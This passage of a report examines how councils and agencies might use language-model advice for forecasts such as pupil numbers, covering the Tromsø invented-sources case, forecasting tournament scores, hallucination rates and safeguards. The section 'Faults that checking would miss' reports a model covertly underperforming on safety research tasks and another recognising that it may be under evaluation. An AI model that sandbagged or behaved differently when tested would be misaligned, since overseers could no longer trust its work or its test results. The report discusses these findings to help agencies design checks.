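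Tromsø municipality then commissioned an outside evaluation. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) found that employees had been left to check their own work and that managers reviewed it too broadly to catch the errors. Nobody had labelled the AI-generated material, although the municipality's guidelines required it. PwC saw no sign that the invented sources had changed the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. This is only partly reassuring, because if the research could not have changed the proposal, the municipality was consulting parents on evidence that made no difference.

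Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skolen min* how their newspaper, iTromsø, spent months trying to get the project's ChatGPT logs. The county governor eventually ruled that freedom of information law covers such logs. In the logs, the project leader tells ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. The municipality's chief executive and its head of education both had to leave their posts.

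Deloitte and Tromsø both had rules about disclosing AI use, and staff broke them. In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after publication.

### The case for such advisers

The same newspaper also made good use of a language model. Giske and colleagues had thousands of pages on Tromsø's schools, including building surveys, budgets and pupil projections. They connected a model to a search system that retrieved relevant passages, and the model answered from those passages with references that a journalist could check. It helped them work out the cost per pupil at each school, which had not been collected in one place in the documents. The municipality then copied the newspaper's figures into its own report.

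A council with one analyst and no statistician could do the same with its planning files. It could also ask a model to list the ways a forecast might fail, or to give a second estimate, and get an answer in minutes. How useful that estimate is depends on how well language models forecast, and the best evidence on this comes from forecasting tournaments.

### How a forecasting tournament keeps score

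The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots forecast real events. A typical bot searches the news, passes what it finds to one or more language models and submits a probability. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

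The organisers combine the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on the bot-only questions. They combine the professionals in the same way, and take the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Once the outcome is known, they compare the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

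If an event happens after the bots gave it a 60% chance and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. If the bots had given it 2% and the professionals 20%, the bots would score −230, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. On questions about quantities, forecasters spread their probability over the possible values, and the score depends on how much they placed near the actual value.

The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average into a more familiar form.

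| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave the true outcome 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer 2026 result, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals may still be slightly better, and four of the ten beat every individual bot. The choice of bots matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

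In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the extrapolation and adds that the systems may be copying the prediction-market prices they can see. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

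Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in people forecasting better than language models. Robert de Neufville has the opposite interest, because he works with an AI forecasting company. He wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. The Metaculus results don't rely on old human forecasts, because the professional forecasters answer new questions every season.

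### From four months to ten years

These results concern questions that resolve within months, but a council deciding on a school needs a forecast for years ahead. In its prompt, Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for questions that resolve within months, but over ten years slow changes add up, as they did in England's primary schools before pupil numbers began to fall.

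Language models also have less information to use when forecasting for local planners. Prediction markets cover elections and interest rates, but nobody trades on how many children will start school in one district in 2032. If part of the models' skill comes from reading market prices, as Good Judgment suspects, that part won't carry over to local planning.

Back-testing a language model is harder too, because its training text may cover the years being forecast. Asked to forecast Queensland's peak demand for January 2024, it might repeat the recorded figure. Researchers avoid this by testing only on events that happened after the training data ended. That usually leaves a year or two of outcomes at most, which is too short a period to test a ten-year forecast.

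A council that scores a 2026 forecast in 2036 will be assessing a model that nobody uses any more. The organisers' best bot in spring 2026 ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The remaining problem is that many agencies may rely on the same model. Suppose a council's own forecast has a typical error of 80 pupils, and a consultant's forecast is equally good. If their errors are independent, the average of the two has a typical error of about 57. If both used the same language model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average has a typical error of 78, so the council gains almost no accuracy by paying for the second forecast. A national department also cannot spot a strange assumption by comparing neighbouring councils if they all got it from the same source.

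The tournaments offer limited evidence that using a variety of bots improves forecasts. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although Metaculus warns that the differences between team sizes are noisy. Price may nevertheless push agencies toward a single supplier. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that technology companies have agreed to sell AI tools to US federal agencies at special prices. She warns from earlier deals of this kind that a free or cheap offer can leave an agency dependent on its supplier.

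### Guesses and probabilities

Planners who ask a language model for facts need to know how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

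If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 2. This rate does not measure how much a model knows, so a council should consider both the rate and the model's knowledge. But the rate most closely matches what went wrong in Australia, Canada and Tromsø, where plausible references took the place of missing ones.

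Forecasts need a different test, because nobody knows the answer when they are made. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, for example if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It rewards calibration along with other things. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

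Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions. The models scored between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than always answering 50%. A prompt that warned against overconfidence did not change accuracy or move the forecasts closer to 50%. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities in light of new evidence, made the forecasts worse.

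Models have improved so much since then that those scores are outdated. The finding about warnings may also be outdated, but planners have no good reason to think that adding "be careful about uncertainty" to a question helps. The tournament results are more encouraging. The team that came within a point of the professionals could not have been badly overconfident, because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. However, that team pooled ten of the best systems, while an official using a chatbot usually gets one model's answer.

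### What officials do with the advice

Good advice helps only if officials use it well. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on how people use advice, in which participants in the Netherlands made hypothetical decisions about school staff. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias.

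The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find what the researchers call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches ethnic stereotypes. This happened whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

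In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that 124 Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations more when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Adding an explanation made no difference. If planners respond the same way, a model's advice would have the most influence where officials need it least, such as when a council that already wants to close a school receives a report recommending closure.

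*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Forecasting may be an exception. Pérez-Ortiz cites a trial in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model's help. In that trial, an assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as a good one, so perhaps some of the gain came from thinking the question through with any assistant.

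None of these experiments followed planners using a current language model on a real decision. They give us reason to measure how officials use the advice, but they are weak evidence of what the results would be.

### Faults that checking would miss

An assurer can catch a reference to an invented book by looking it up, but some faults can't be seen in the document. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. There is no evidence that a pupil forecast would cause the same behaviour. If it did, a report could have real references and correct sums but leave out the better method or the most worrying scenario. To notice this, the assurer would need to know what better work looks like, which usually means having someone else attempt the same task independently.

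Thorough testing before purchase, the usual safeguard, gives weaker evidence of how a model will behave in a planning office if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test. Scoring a model's real forecasts avoids part of the problem, because the model is then tested on the work itself and nobody can know the right answer in advance.

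### Safeguards and their costs

An agency can run the language model alongside its existing method for a while and act only on the existing one. This takes staff time and patience. If the model's forecasts are closer to the actual outcome than the existing method's in 60% of planning areas, the agency needs about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. A council with 20 planning areas gets 20 comparisons a year from its one-year forecasts, so it would need ten years alone. Ten such councils could pool their comparisons and finish in one year, or somewhat longer if their errors were correlated.

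Logging each forecast before the outcome is known costs almost nothing. The log should hold the question, the model's version, the date and every answer, including unused ones. Suppose a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 60 pupils, and an official asks five times and keeps the highest. On average, the chosen figure will be about 70 pupils above the model's typical answer, and only a full log would show this. However, staff who know the log may become public may switch to private AI accounts. Tromsø's employees already had accounts with open AI services, where the municipality had little control over its data.

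Keeping one model version fixed lets an auditor rerun a forecast later and find the source of an error, but it also means using an older model. The best bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap with the professionals between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and an agency that had frozen its model in 2025 would have missed the improvement. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, so an agency could require continued access in its contract or choose a model whose files it can download and store. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same version throughout a planning round, then run the old and new versions side by side when switching.

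The easiest safeguard is to compare the system with a simple baseline. For pupil numbers, the baseline is the cohort ratio, which an analyst can calculate in a spreadsheet in an afternoon. For a summary of research, it could be a summary written by an analyst with a library search and the same deadline. The main drawback is that the comparison may show that an expensive system adds nothing, and the people who bought it may not want to publish that result.

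Finally, a named official can sign the advice, which also makes it easier to settle who is legally responsible. Signing is useful only if the official has time to check the advice. The Australian department listed at least 141 footnotes for Deloitte's final report. Looking them all up at ten minutes each would take about 24 hours, or three working days, which is a small amount of work for a A$440,000 contract. But the department had allowed two days for its last comments, and officials spent some of that time on broken links. An official who had to sign on such a schedule would take the blame for errors she had no time to find, so the agency should set aside time for checking when it commissions the work.
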